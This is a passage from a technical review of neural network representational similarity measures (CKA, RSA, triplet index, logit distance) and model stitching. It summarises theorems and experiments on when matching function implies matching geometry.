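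Later work suggests that large differences are less common when the architecture is fixed. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of a single type from many random starts on similar tasks. On the adding task, linear regression could predict any network's activity almost perfectly from any other's. To find different solutions, they had to penalise similarity to an earlier network during training.

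Qian and Pehlevan could not use CKA or RSA for the penalty, because a network could keep the old solution and bring either score close to 0 by adding large activity irrelevant to the task. Adding such activity also makes the new network harder to predict from the old one, but it does not make the old network harder to predict from the new one. In the opening example, X explains only 1% of the variance in Z, while Z explains all of the variance in X. They therefore penalised how well the old network could be predicted from the new one. They applied the penalty only to activity that the readout ignores, since any two networks that solve the task must share the rest.

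The penalised networks often stored information in oscillations instead of fixed points. They usually performed slightly worse than ordinary networks under the training conditions, and the differences were larger under other conditions. On a task that required remembering an angle, one penalised network did significantly better than ordinary networks when both the noise and the memory load were high, and significantly worse when the memory load was low. Low similarity was thus a sign of different behaviour on unusual inputs, even though the networks had learned the same task.

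Such differences can also arise without a penalty. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) found that networks trained on the same task with the same loss function can differ in structure but have the same input-output relationship.

### Measures that resist outliers

*Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (Soares, Gawade and colleagues, 2026) proposes the triplet similarity index, which limits the influence of any single input. For every set of three inputs, the index records whether the first is closer to the second or to the third in each network. The score is the share of sets with the same result in both networks, and unrelated representations score about 0.5.

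If only $u$ of $n$ inputs keep their positions and the rest move anywhere, the index between the original and the altered activations is at least

$$\frac{u(u-1)(u-2)}{n(n-1)(n-2)},$$

because questions about three unmoved inputs keep their answers. For one outlier among 10,000 points, this minimum is 0.9997, however far the outlier moves. Soares and colleagues tested the index by moving 2% of the points in a set of 1,000 by increasing distances. The index stayed at about 0.94, the theoretical minimum, while CKA fell nearly to zero. So did two measures based on nearest neighbours, because they found neighbours by inner product, and a very long vector can have a large inner product with many others.

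Islam, Liu and Sarkar (2025), in *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment*, instead modify CKA. Their version compares each input only with its nearest neighbours and gives every input the same total weight. When they repeated the test with two separated clouds, its score levelled off as the shift grew, while ordinary CKA kept falling. The block structure also largely disappeared from the CKA map of a ResNet-50. On a benchmark that includes comparisons with models' outputs, they found that their measure ranked best for vision models but behind CKA for language models.

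Resistance to outliers helps most when only a few inputs move. If half of them do, as in the test with two clouds, the guaranteed minimum for the triplet index is only about 0.13, well below the chance level. Unused activity that varies across all the inputs also lowers the index. Networks X and Z always give the same output as each other, but their triplet index is only 0.57 because Z's unused unit places every input far from half of the others. We can tell that this has no effect on the output only by looking at the readout's weights.

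## When the same function forces the same geometry

Activity that the readout ignores can change a network's geometry without changing its output, so the same function can force the same geometry only if something rules that activity out. Suppose the inputs are the four pairs $(\pm1, \pm1)$, the target is the first coordinate $x_1$, and the hidden layer holds $(x_1, kx_2)$. With readout weights of 1 and 0, the output is $x_1$ for every $k$, but the distances between hidden activations depend on $k$.

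The output is $x_1$ for every $k$, but the linear CKA between the network with $k = 0$ and any other is $1/\sqrt{1+k^4}$, which is about 0.01 at $k = 10$. If the sum of squared weights, $2 + k^2$, must be as small as possible, then $k$ must be 0. The first unit could still have an incoming weight of $s$ and a readout weight of $1/s$, but $s^2 + 1/s^2$ is smallest at $s = 1$. The hidden layer can then only be rotated or reflected, which doesn't change its geometry.

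### All the solutions of a two-layer linear network

Braun and colleagues extend this reasoning to every two-layer linear network, $W_2W_1x$, that minimises squared error. They distinguish input directions that help to predict the target (like $x_1$), directions that vary in the training data but are irrelevant to the target (like $x_2$), and unobserved directions, which never vary in training (like a third coordinate that is always 0).

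They then divide the solutions into four classes. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training input.

| Class | Which weights belong to it | Gram matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solutions | all weights with the lowest possible training error | almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares solutions | those with the smallest overall map $W_2W_1$, so unobserved directions don't affect the output | almost arbitrary |
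| Minimum representation-norm solutions | those with the smallest $\lVert X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | unique |
| Minimum weight-norm solutions | those with the smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$ | unique |

To show how much freedom the first two classes allow, Braun and colleagues trained a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy of living things and objects. Each item was a random list of 16 numbers, and the 31 outputs indicated which branches the item belonged to. They found weights that solved the task perfectly but made the table of hidden activations look like an elephant when drawn as an image. The Gram matrix of that layer had clear structure that was unrelated to the hierarchy.

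Irrelevant inputs can even enter the units that the readout uses, as long as the readout cancels them. In the opening example, the hidden layer could be $(x_1 + 3x_2,\ x_2)$ with readout weights 1 and −3, and the output would still be $x_1$.

In the two minimum-norm classes, the function determines the geometry. Let $F$ be the matrix of outputs, $D$ the matrix of inputs (both with one row per input), and $W = W_2W_1$. In this notation, their Gram matrices are

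$$XX^\top = (FF^\top)^{1/2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad XX^\top = D\,(W^\top W)^{1/2}D^\top$$

for minimum representation norm and minimum weight norm respectively. The power of one half denotes the matrix square root, the positive semidefinite matrix that gives the original when multiplied by itself.

The square root comes from splitting each component's size between two layers. If a component of the output has size $s$ and the hidden layer represents it at size $a$, the readout must multiply it by $s/a$. The total penalty $a^2 + s^2/a^2$ is smallest when $a^2 = s$, so components that contribute more to the output have more variance in the hidden layer, and components that contribute nothing have none. This rules out a large unused component, but a small, useful one can still have little influence on CKA.

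The implication runs only from function to geometry, since networks that output $x_1$ and $-x_1$ have the same minimum-norm geometry.

### What these classes do to similarity scores

Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random through each class of solutions and compared their hidden layers along the way. How well linear regression could predict one network from another depended more on their classes than on whether they computed the same function. Among networks with different functions, least-squares solutions were the best predictors and minimum weight-norm solutions the worst, because least-squares solutions also carry irrelevant input directions, which the regression can use as extra predictors. However, the task had only four training examples, and a layer with four independent directions can predict any activations on four inputs, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect.

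Pearson RSA on Euclidean distances fluctuated unpredictably whenever one of the networks was a least-squares solution, even if both computed the same function. Between minimum-norm solutions it stayed constant, but it was below 1 when one network had minimum representation norm and the other had minimum weight norm, because minimising different norms can give different Gram matrices for the same function. Suppose a network copies two uncorrelated inputs to its outputs, and one input is three times as large as the other. The ratio of their variances in the hidden layer is 3 to 1 under minimum representation norm and 9 to 1 under minimum weight norm, so CKA between the two solutions is 0.98. The same function guarantees the same geometry only if both networks minimise the same norm.

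### Which kinds of robustness select a geometry

A network has no reason to minimise these norms unless training or some other pressure favours it. Braun and colleagues show that robustness to noise in the weights is one such pressure. If $\Xi_1$ and $\Xi_2$ are random disturbances of the two weight matrices, the output changes by

$$W_2\,\Xi_1x \;+\; \Xi_2W_1x \;+\; \Xi_2\,\Xi_1x .$$

The expected square of the first term is proportional to $\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$. The expected square of the second, summed over the training inputs, is proportional to $\lVert X\rVert_F^2$, and that of the third doesn't depend on the weights. With suitably scaled noise, the solutions with the lowest expected error are therefore exactly those with minimum representation norm.

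Suppose each readout weight in the opening example has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected squared error is then $0.01(1 + k^2)$. At $k = 0$ this is 0.01, but at $k = 10$ it is 1.01, slightly more than the variance of the target. The second unit's readout weight is zero on average, but any error in that weight adds some of the unit's large activity to the output.

Noise in the inputs has no such effect. A disturbance $\xi$ of the input changes the output by $W_2W_1\xi$, which depends on the overall map but not on how the two layers divide it, so $k$ drops out in the example. Errors on new inputs also depend only on the overall map. Robustness to input noise favours least-squares solutions, whose geometry is almost arbitrary, and good generalisation constrains the geometry just as little. Two linear networks could therefore have the same test accuracy and the same response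 to noisy inputs without having similar hidden layers.

To test whether the same holds beyond linear networks, Braun and colleagues trained ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST. They altered one of them until its activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. This preserved only the labels on those images, so they also applied four changes that were meant to leave the outputs intact:

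- rescaling units, with the opposite change to their outgoing weights
- adding units with zero outgoing weights
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights
- changing weights for input directions absent from the training data.

Across eight random starts, input noise harmed only the networks whose weights had been changed for directions absent from the data. Noise in the weights harmed the other three kinds of changed network more than it harmed the originals. Of those three, duplication did the least damage because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the test error.

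### ReLU networks of any width

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, prove similar results for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They start from a list of known ways to change a network's weights without changing its output for any input. In the hidden layer, these changes all add, duplicate or rescale features, where a feature is one unit's response across the inputs. The Gram matrix is a sum of one term per unit, so it splits into an essential part, from features that the function requires, and an auxiliary part, from features that have zero weight in the output or whose effects on it cancel.

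Wider networks have more room for auxiliary features, so for a fixed function, the range of possible RSA scores against a fixed reference, such as a brain recording, grows with width until it reaches a maximum that doesn't depend on the function. If the number of test inputs is at most one more than the input dimension, that maximum range almost always runs from nearly −1 to nearly 1. The range becomes this wide once the network has $n(n-1)/2 - 1$ more units than the function requires, where $n$ is the number of test inputs. For 100 images, that means 4,949 extra units.

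Here too, minimising the weights removes the freedom. It eliminates the auxiliary part and scales each essential feature according to its contribution to the output. Under some further conditions, only one Gram matrix remains, however wide the network is.

"The same function" means the same output for every possible input, not only for the task's inputs. Theiss and colleagues illustrate this with XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is on. Gradient descent found six different two-unit networks that solved the task, and they formed two families. The families gave different outputs at points between the task's inputs, and their Gram matrices were nearly uncorrelated. All six functions meet the conditions for a unique minimum-norm geometry, but that geometry can differ between the families because their functions differ.

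### When output probabilities determine the last layer

Another way to rule out unused activity is to require that the outputs depend on every direction of the layer. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that give label $y$ the probability

$$P(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\!\big(h(x)^\top v_y\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\!\big(h(x)^\top v_{y'}\big)},$$

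where $h(x)$ is the last hidden layer's response and $v_y$ is a vector of readout weights for the label. The family includes many classifiers, as well as language models like GPT-2, whose labels are the possible next tokens.

If two such models give identical probabilities, their last layers differ only by an invertible linear map. The proof takes one label $y_0$ as a reference and subtracts log-probabilities, which removes the denominator:

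$$\log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y_0\mid x) = h(x)^\top(v_y - v_{y_0}).$$

The left-hand side is the same for both models. If we choose as many other labels as the layer has units and put the vectors $v_y - v_{y_0}$ into the columns of a matrix $V$, then $V^\top h(x) = V'^\top h'(x)$ for every input, where the primes mark the second model. If $V$ is invertible, $h(x) = (V^\top)^{-1}V'^\top h'(x)$.

This depends on a diversity condition, which requires both the activations and the differences between label vectors to span the whole layer. The condition excludes the opening example, whose readout ignores the second unit. It also requires more labels than units, which language models usually satisfy easily. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens but a much narrower last layer. A ten-label classifier can satisfy the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units.

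When the condition holds, every canonical correlation between the two layers is 1. CKA can still be lower, because an invertible linear map can stretch some directions more than others. If a layer has two uncorrelated units of equal variance and the map multiplies one of them by ten, CKA is 0.71. Identical probabilities therefore guarantee that the layers match under CCA, but the distances between representations can still differ.

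#### Nearly identical probabilities are not enough

Separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities. Researchers usually measure how close the probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and Nielsen and colleagues prove that an arbitrarily small KL divergence doesn't guarantee similar representations.

Their construction gives each label its own direction in the last layer, with that label's inputs clustered around it. The second model permutes the labels' directions and moves each cluster along with its label, so that different labels become neighbours. Both models still give the correct label the highest probability. As the label vectors grow longer, that probability approaches 1 in both models and their KL divergence approaches zero, while the hidden activations don't change. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence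 from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

This is because KL divergence depends little on how a model divides a tiny probability among wrong answers. Suppose one model gives three labels the probabilities 0.998, 0.0019 and 0.0001, and another swaps the last two. The KL divergence is only 0.005, but the log-probability of each unlikely label differs by 2.9 between the models. Differences in log-probability determine the last layer, as the derivation above shows.

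Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance that uses log-probabilities directly. For each label, let $\psi_y$ be the standard deviation over inputs of $\log P(y\mid x) - \log P(y_0\mid x)$. The first part of the distance is built from

$$\mathrm{SD}_x\!\left[\frac{\log P(y\mid x)}{\psi_y} - \frac{\log P'(y\mid x)}{\psi'_y}\right],$$

and takes the largest such value over the labels, including a matching term for the reference label. A second part exchanges the roles of inputs and labels, and two further terms, with a very small weight, make the whole a proper distance. If it is at most $\varepsilon$ and the layers have $p$ units, then a dissimilarity score between the representations is at most $2p\varepsilon$. The score has a maximum of 1, so the guarantee says something only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2p)$. For a layer of 1,000 units, that is 0.0005.

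Their CIFAR-10 experiment used image classifiers with only two units in the last hidden layer, so that the clusters could be plotted directly. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one training run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The two models had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their mean canonical correlation was 0.55, so equally good models can arrange categories differently. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which means their outputs were not nearly identical. Their distance under the new measure was about 1.55, and the guarantee for two units applies only below 0.25.

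Nielsen and colleagues found that wider networks learned more similar representations on artificial tasks in which the label depended on a point's angle. They trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, and kept those with over 90% accuracy. The average distance between output distributions also fell as width increased, as did the spread of those distances. The last layer always had two units, so only the earlier layers widened. The extra width gave training more freedom but produced more consistent results, which one would not predict from the set of possible solutions alone.

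A follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaces this distance with a simpler one, the root mean squared difference between the models' logits (the numbers $h(x)^\top v_y$ that go into the probabilities, centred over the labels). A small logit distance guarantees a high mean canonical correlation, although the guarantee weakens if the logits vary little along some direction. If both models give every label a probability of at least some $\tau$, KL divergence limits the logit distance:

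$$(\text{logit distance})^2 \le \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}.$$

With $\tau = 0.001$, a KL divergence of 0.0001 still allows a squared logit distance of 19. A better proof could improve the dependence on $\tau$ by at most logarithmic factors, so the guarantee would still be weak.

This matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained to minimise KL divergence could match the teacher's predictions but lose features that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the logits kept more of this linear structure.

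### Hard tasks and minimal networks

The identifiability results cover only the last layer. Yamins and Nayebi ask when a match there forces a match in earlier layers. Their theory formalises the contravariance principle, an earlier proposal by Rosa Cao and Yamins that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two are likely to be similar.

Weak and strong alignment both compare the values that enter each unit before the nonlinear step. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map turns one layer's values into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if each unit in one network is a rescaled copy of a single unit in the other. Weak alignment is unaffected by rotations and stretches, while strong alignment depends on the individual units, as the soft matching score does.

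The theory uses three further definitions, given here for ReLU networks:

- A unit is *used* if its incoming value is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. A unit that is always on or always off contributes nothing nonlinear.
- A task is *hard* for a layer if no network of the given architecture can reach a chosen loss without many used units there. Write $m$ for the smallest number that suffices.
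- A layer is *minimal* if its units are distinct and none is redundant, so there are no duplicates or groups whose effects cancel.

By the first theorem, if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, every used unit in the earlier layer has a counterpart in the other network. If the task requires $m$ used units in a layer of $d$ units, at least a fraction $m/d of the layer's units match. For example, if a task requires 600 used units in a layer of 1,000, at least 60% of the layer's units match.

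The proof uses the points where a rectifier switches on. Suppose a unit in network A switches on where roundness exceeds 0. The slope of the next layer's values changes abruptly at that boundary. If the nearest candidate in network B switches on where roundness plus gloss exceeds 0, B's slopes change along a different boundary. An affine map that loses no information cannot move or remove such a change, so the next layers could not be weakly aligned. Weak alignment therefore requires the boundaries to coincide, and two linear functions that are zero in the same places are multiples of each other.

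The second theorem is that if two minimal networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, they are strongly aligned at the layer before it. Strong alignment implies weak alignment, so the same result then applies to each earlier layer in turn. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The exceptions occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

When the late layers match only approximately, errors can grow with each step back to an earlier layer. The upper limit on the share of badly matched units contains a product of squared error factors, one for each layer. If every factor were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate the factors for any real network, so the theorem can't yet be used to predict how much alignment to expect.

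#### Why raw RSA and CKA can still be low

Two networks can have the same distinct units but different distances between inputs, because they can contain different numbers of copies of each unit. In the earlier pair of networks that each duplicated a different unit, linear regression predicts each network perfectly from the other. But if each network has $M$ copies of its duplicated unit, their linear CKA is $2M/(M^2+1)$, which is 0.6 for three copies.

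Yamins and Nayebi separate the Gram matrix into a core, which comes from the units that a minimal version of the network would keep, and a remainder due to redundant features. The function generally determines which units contribute to the core, but not how strongly each one does. They therefore propose merging duplicates, removing redundant features and giving each remaining unit the same scale before computing RSA or CKA. Under the theorems' assumptions, exact weak alignment then implies a score of 1.

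Minimality removes the copies, but it doesn't fix the scale of ReLU units, since multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the function unchanged. Two minimal ReLU networks with the same function can therefore have a raw CKA of 0.71, as in the earlier example of a stretched unit. Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, doesn't allow this rescaling. If the units of two minimal softplus networks match exactly, their raw distances are also equal.

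In brain recordings, how neurons are sampled can have the same effect as duplication. Neighbouring neurons often respond alike, so an electrode array that densely covers one patch records many near-copies of some features and few of others. Recording more neurons from the same patch would reduce ordinary sampling error but not this bias.

Conversely, a very high CKA guarantees a good fit. Yamins and Nayebi prove that as linear CKA approaches 1, so does the share of variance in one representation that an affine map from the other can predict.

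### How the results differ

Each result starts from a different kind of functional match and gives a different kind of geometric match.

| Source | What must match exactly | Extra conditions | What then matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | the function of a two-layer linear network | both networks minimise the same norm | all distances, so CKA is 1 |
| Theiss and colleagues | the function of a ReLU network with one hidden layer | minimum weight norm, and the networks differ only by changes in the catalogue | all distances, so CKA is 1 |
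| Nielsen and colleagues | the probability of every label | no unused directions, and more labels than units | the last layer up to an invertible linear map, so CCA is 1 but CKA may not be |
| Yamins and Nayebi | the values at a late layer, up to an affine map | minimal networks, outside the exceptional set | single units in earlier layers, up to scale |

None of these results starts from equal accuracy or from agreement on the top label. Yamins and Nayebi describe performance on a hard task as enough to force alignment, but the zippering theorem assumes that the values at a late layer match. This is a substantial assumption for classifiers since, as Nielsen and colleagues show, logits can be far apart even when the probabilities are nearly equal.

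Theiss and colleagues also dispute the contravariance principle. They argue that a harder task need not narrow the set of solutions if networks grow along with the tasks, because the extra units offset the added constraints. This is mathematically compatible with the position of Yamins and Nayebi, who restrict their theorem to minimal networks and use the same decomposition to explain why raw RSA can vary. The two groups disagree about whether the networks people train are close to minimal.

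### Whether trained networks meet the conditions

Many training procedures explicitly penalise large weights, and stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights using small batches of data, also favours some solutions over others. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) analyses deep linear networks placed between fixed invertible maps. Almost all the weights that minimise the loss give unaligned hidden layers, because any invertible map can go into one layer and its inverse into the next. But SGD with a finite learning rate behaves approximately as if the loss contained an extra penalty on the squared gradient. Moving these maps between layers changes the gradients without changing the output, so the penalty selects solutions whose hidden layers differ only by rotation and scale. This holds even between networks of different depths trained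 on different linear transformations of the same data. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports such alignment between every pair of layers in two six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed MNIST images.

The theorem assumes that prediction errors are independent of the inputs and that training reaches the best possible solution. It also implies that all layers of such a network have the same geometry, which is not true of ordinary deep classifiers, whose layers CKA can tell apart almost perfectly. Ziyin and Chuang note that the gradient penalty and weight decay often favor different solutions, so networks trained with different amounts of weight decay could end up with different geometries.

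Training settings can affect the geometry even when the task stays the same. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) found that recurrent networks with small output weights had very similar internal activity, apart from rotations. Networks with large output weights solved the same tasks, but their activity differed visibly from one network to another. Small output weights require the main internal activity to drive the output, while large ones allow the output to depend on a small part of that activity.

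The evidence on minimality is mixed. Some large image classifiers develop a dominant component that can be removed without reducing accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with minimum norms. In support of minimality, Yamins and Nayebi cite comparisons of AlexNet-like networks trained from different random starts. These networks were close to weakly aligned before each nonlinear step and much less so after it, but their alignment rose again at the next layer, as one would expect if the nonlinear units are in use and later weights suppress the differences between networks. For Transformers, they argue that single units should match inside the feedforward parts and whole attention heads inside the attention parts. They expect only weak alignment in the residual stream, the running total to which those parts add their outputs.

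Yamins and Nayebi also argue that $m$ is probably a sizeable share of a layer's width in real networks, because larger language models keep reaching lower losses, which suggests that they use the added capacity. They propose to estimate $m$ by pruning units or retraining networks with narrower layers. Such experiments can only set an upper limit on $m$. If a network with 300 used units reaches the required loss, then $m$ is at most 300. If training fails at that width, gradient descent may have missed a solution. The theorem needs a lower limit, so these experiments could show that a task is too easy for the guarantee to apply, but they couldn't prove that a task is hard enough.

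## Feeding one network's activations into another

Model stitching tests whether one network's readout can work with another network's activations. The experimenter takes the first part of network A (the sender) and the last part of network B (the receiver), and trains a small map $s$ between them. For an input $x$, the stitched network's output is

$$g_B\big(s(h_A(x))\big).$$

Only $s$ changes during training. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) defines the stitching penalty as the lowest loss the stitched network can reach minus the receiver's own loss. If the loss is the error rate, a penalty of 3% means that replacing B's first layers with A's lowers accuracy by three percentage points.

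The stitching test avoids two earlier failures of CKA because it includes a readout. In the eight-input example, network X answers by the sign of b and network Y by the sign of c. Their CKA is 0.9999, but no map from X's units can make Y's readout reproduce Y's answers on more than half of the inputs. Networks X and Z have a CKA of only 0.01, but they stitch perfectly in both directions because the map can drop Z's large unused unit or set it to zero.

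### Choosing the map and its training target

The map has to be simple, or it could solve the task by itself. Researchers usually apply the same linear map at every position in a convolutional network's activation grid (a 1×1 convolution), or to every token in a Transformer. Bansal and colleagues also tried convolutions that combine up to 9×9 neighbouring positions, but the error hardly changed. As a control, they used an untrained network as the sender. The penalty was high at later layers, so the map could not make up for missing features. It was low at the earliest layers, where trained and untrained networks are also similar by CKA.

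There are three common training targets:

| Target | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and the label |
| Receiver's outputs | cross-entropy between the stitched network's output and $g_B(h_B(x))$ |
| Receiver's activations (direct matching) | distance between $s(h_A(x))$ and $h_B(x)$ |

The first two are forms of task-loss matching. Direct matching with a linear map is ordinary linear regression, so it has an exact solution and its fit does not use the readout.

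Whether the map is trained on labels or on Y's outputs can decide the result. Suppose a map feeds X's activations into Y, and the correct label is the sign of b. A map trained on labels can put b where Y's readout uses c. The stitched network then makes no errors, although Y alone is right only half the time. A map trained on Y's outputs has to reproduce c, which it cannot do from X's activations.

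### Stitching accuracy and similarity scores

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, stitched together image classifiers that had the same architecture but different random initializations. When they trained the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's outputs, the stitched ResNet-20 networks came close to the receiver's accuracy at most layers. The lowest result, just after the first convolution, was 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Matching the activations directly worked well at many layers but failed badly at several others.

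They also stitched larger networks that recognise 40 attributes of celebrities' faces. Task-loss matching gave 99.8% to 100.1% of the receiver's accuracy, and direct matching gave 98.7% to 100.0%. Always guessing the more common answer for each attribute would give 87.6%, so these figures are less impressive than they look.

To compare stitching with similarity scores, Csiszárik and colleagues started from the direct-matching solution and trained the map further on the receiver's outputs. As the stitched network improved, the CKA between the mapped activations and the receiver's own activations fell. The variance explained by regression also fell, which was inevitable because direct matching had already maximised it. CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, so it could not reflect the change, and SVCCA fluctuated without tracking performance.

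A second experiment deliberately lowered CKA. It stitched a network to itself, starting with a map that changed nothing, and penalized high CKA between the activations before and after the map. CKA dropped below 0.7 while accuracy stayed essentially the same. For comparison, stitches between separately trained networks had an average CKA of 0.922 for ResNets and 0.883 for a simpler ten-layer network.

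Networks can also differ substantially by CKA without a large stitching penalty. Bansal and colleagues compared a network trained on CIFAR-10 labels with one that had learned its features without labels. CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 across layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded 3%. Stitching can also show which of two representations is more useful to a given readout, whereas CKA gives the same score in both directions. For example, stitching in early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

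The two methods disagree partly because the readout depends on some directions much more than others. When Csiszárik and colleagues restricted the map to 4, 8 or 16 directions, task-loss matching outperformed direct matching, which selects directions by the variance they explain.

### Stitches between layers that should not match

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) took 16 small ResNets and stitched every layer of each network into every layer of every other. Accuracy was close to 90% whenever the sending layer's relative depth in its network was at least that of the receiving layer, so late layers stitched well into much earlier ones. If stitching accuracy measured similarity, each layer should have stitched best into its counterpart.

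For example, suppose a layer has two independent units, $u$ and $v$, that each equal +1 or −1. The next layer computes their product $p$, and the network answers "same" when $p$ is positive. We can feed $p$ back into the earlier layer with the map $p \mapsto (p, 1)$. The network then computes $p \times 1 = p$ and always answers correctly. But for an input that normally produces (−1, −1) in the earlier layer, that layer now holds (1, 1).

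Direct matching does not select this stitch. Neither $u$ nor $v$ correlates with $p$, so the best linear prediction is (0, 0) for every input, and the network's output no longer depends on the input.

Hernandez and colleagues suspected that their maps also produced abnormal activations that happened to give the right label. They compared the mapped activations with the receiver's normal ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to show whether this was true.

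Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence. For each layer, they trained a detector to separate its normal activations on CIFAR-10 from its activations on unrelated images. In most cases, the detectors completely separated the activations produced by task-loss matching from normal ones. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, even though training started from a map that changed nothing. When direct matching gave high accuracy, its activations looked normal.

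They also tested how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself, or to its counterpart in a network with a different random initialization. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and 8.3% for the Transformer.

| Method | Itself, ResNet-18 | Itself, Transformer | Counterpart, ResNet-18 | Counterpart, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
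| Direct matching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, remaining distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

This test puts task-loss matching at a disadvantage, because when many layers stitch almost perfectly, tiny differences in accuracy determine which one ranks first. The receiver really can classify images from those layers' activations, but its high accuracy isn't evidence that the layers are alike.

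Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching suitable for showing a lack of functional similarity. This requires a good search for the map, because training can get stuck. Csiszárik and colleagues trained 50 maps from random starts and 50 from the direct-matching solution. Those that started from the direct-matching solution performed consistently well, but some of those with random starts did not.

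### Why one direction is not enough

Almudévar and Ortega prove that functional similarity implies perfect stitching in both directions if each readout is optimal for its layer and the map can be any function. If neither representation adds information about the label to the other, the label probabilities given A's activations equal those given B's activations for the same input. A map can therefore send each of A's activations to any activation of B with the same label probabilities, and B's readout then gives the correct probabilities. The same argument works from B to A.

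Their example is a layer's input and output. Stitching from input to output always works, because the layer itself can serve as the map. Stitching from output to input is likely to fail if the layer discards information. In the product example, it fails if the task is to report $u$, because $p$ contains no information about $u$. It succeeds if the task is to report whether $u$ and $v$ are the same, because the layer has discarded only information the task doesn't need.

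Restricting the map to affine functions can reverse which direction is easier. No affine map from $u$ and $v$ gives the sign of $p$ for all four combinations, so stitching from input to output now fails, while stitching from output to input still works. This fits the results of Hernandez and colleagues, whose maps could not replace several missing layers but could carry label information back to an earlier one.

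Almudévar and Ortega measured stitching accuracy in both directions for 12,459 pairs of layers. The two accuracies were often nearly equal but sometimes very different, so they used the lower one as their score.

The theorem is stated as an equivalence, so perfect stitching in both directions would also prove functional similarity. This converse does not hold if the networks make errors. Suppose each network has one unit that matches a yes-or-no label 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Copying either unit into the other network leaves the loss unchanged, so both stitches are perfect by the theorem's definition. But the two units together predict the label better than either one alone, so each adds information to the other, and the original networks agree on only 82% of inputs. The problem disappears if both stitched networks have zero loss, because each representation then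 determines the label completely.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested whether stitching can distinguish networks known to use different features, using images of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The receiver had learned to name the digit when the colour was random, and one sender had learned to name the colour when the digit was random. The researchers then trained the map between the two networks on images in which each digit always had the same colour. At all five layers tested, the stitched network was more accurate than the receiver alone.

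The colour network's activations might still have contained some information about shape. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained another sender on plain patches of colour, used a receiver trained on grey digits, and trained and tested the map on plain patches. The stitched networks were 100% accurate at every layer, although the sender's images contained no digits. The receiver itself was 99.0% accurate on digits.

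They also replaced the sender with random noise, making 6,000 noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one per class. These copies also stitched successfully into a digit classifier. When the receiver was an ImageNet classifier, similar clusters gave less than 5% accuracy at the first two stitching points but 96.6% to 100% at the later ones.

Smith and colleagues suggest that stitching works largely because the sender's activations form well-separated clusters. In the digit experiment, accuracy fell as they added noise around the cluster centres. The algebra supports this explanation, because an unrestricted affine map can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as the centres do not all lie in a space of fewer than nine dimensions. Those ten points could be the receiver's responses to one clear picture of each digit, which its readout already labels correctly. A 1×1 convolution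 has less freedom, because it must use the same map at every position.

Stitching can also succeed when two networks always give different answers. Smith and colleagues stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted every label by one, so that a picture of a 7 counted as an 8. The stitching still worked, especially in later layers.

A successful stitch shows that the receiver's readout can get the required labels from the sender's activations through that particular map. The two networks may still use different features, and they may have given different answers before stitching.

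Even successful stitching at the last layer is little evidence about the receiving network. In another test, a linear map fed an ImageNet classifier's activations into the final layer of a birdsong classifier. The stitched network identified ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with the birdsong network's 78.0% on its own task. But a linear map followed by a linear readout is itself a linear classifier, so this result mainly shows that a linear probe could separate the ImageNet classes. At earlier layers, accuracy ranged from 15.4% to 75.6%.

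### Testing what each network ignores

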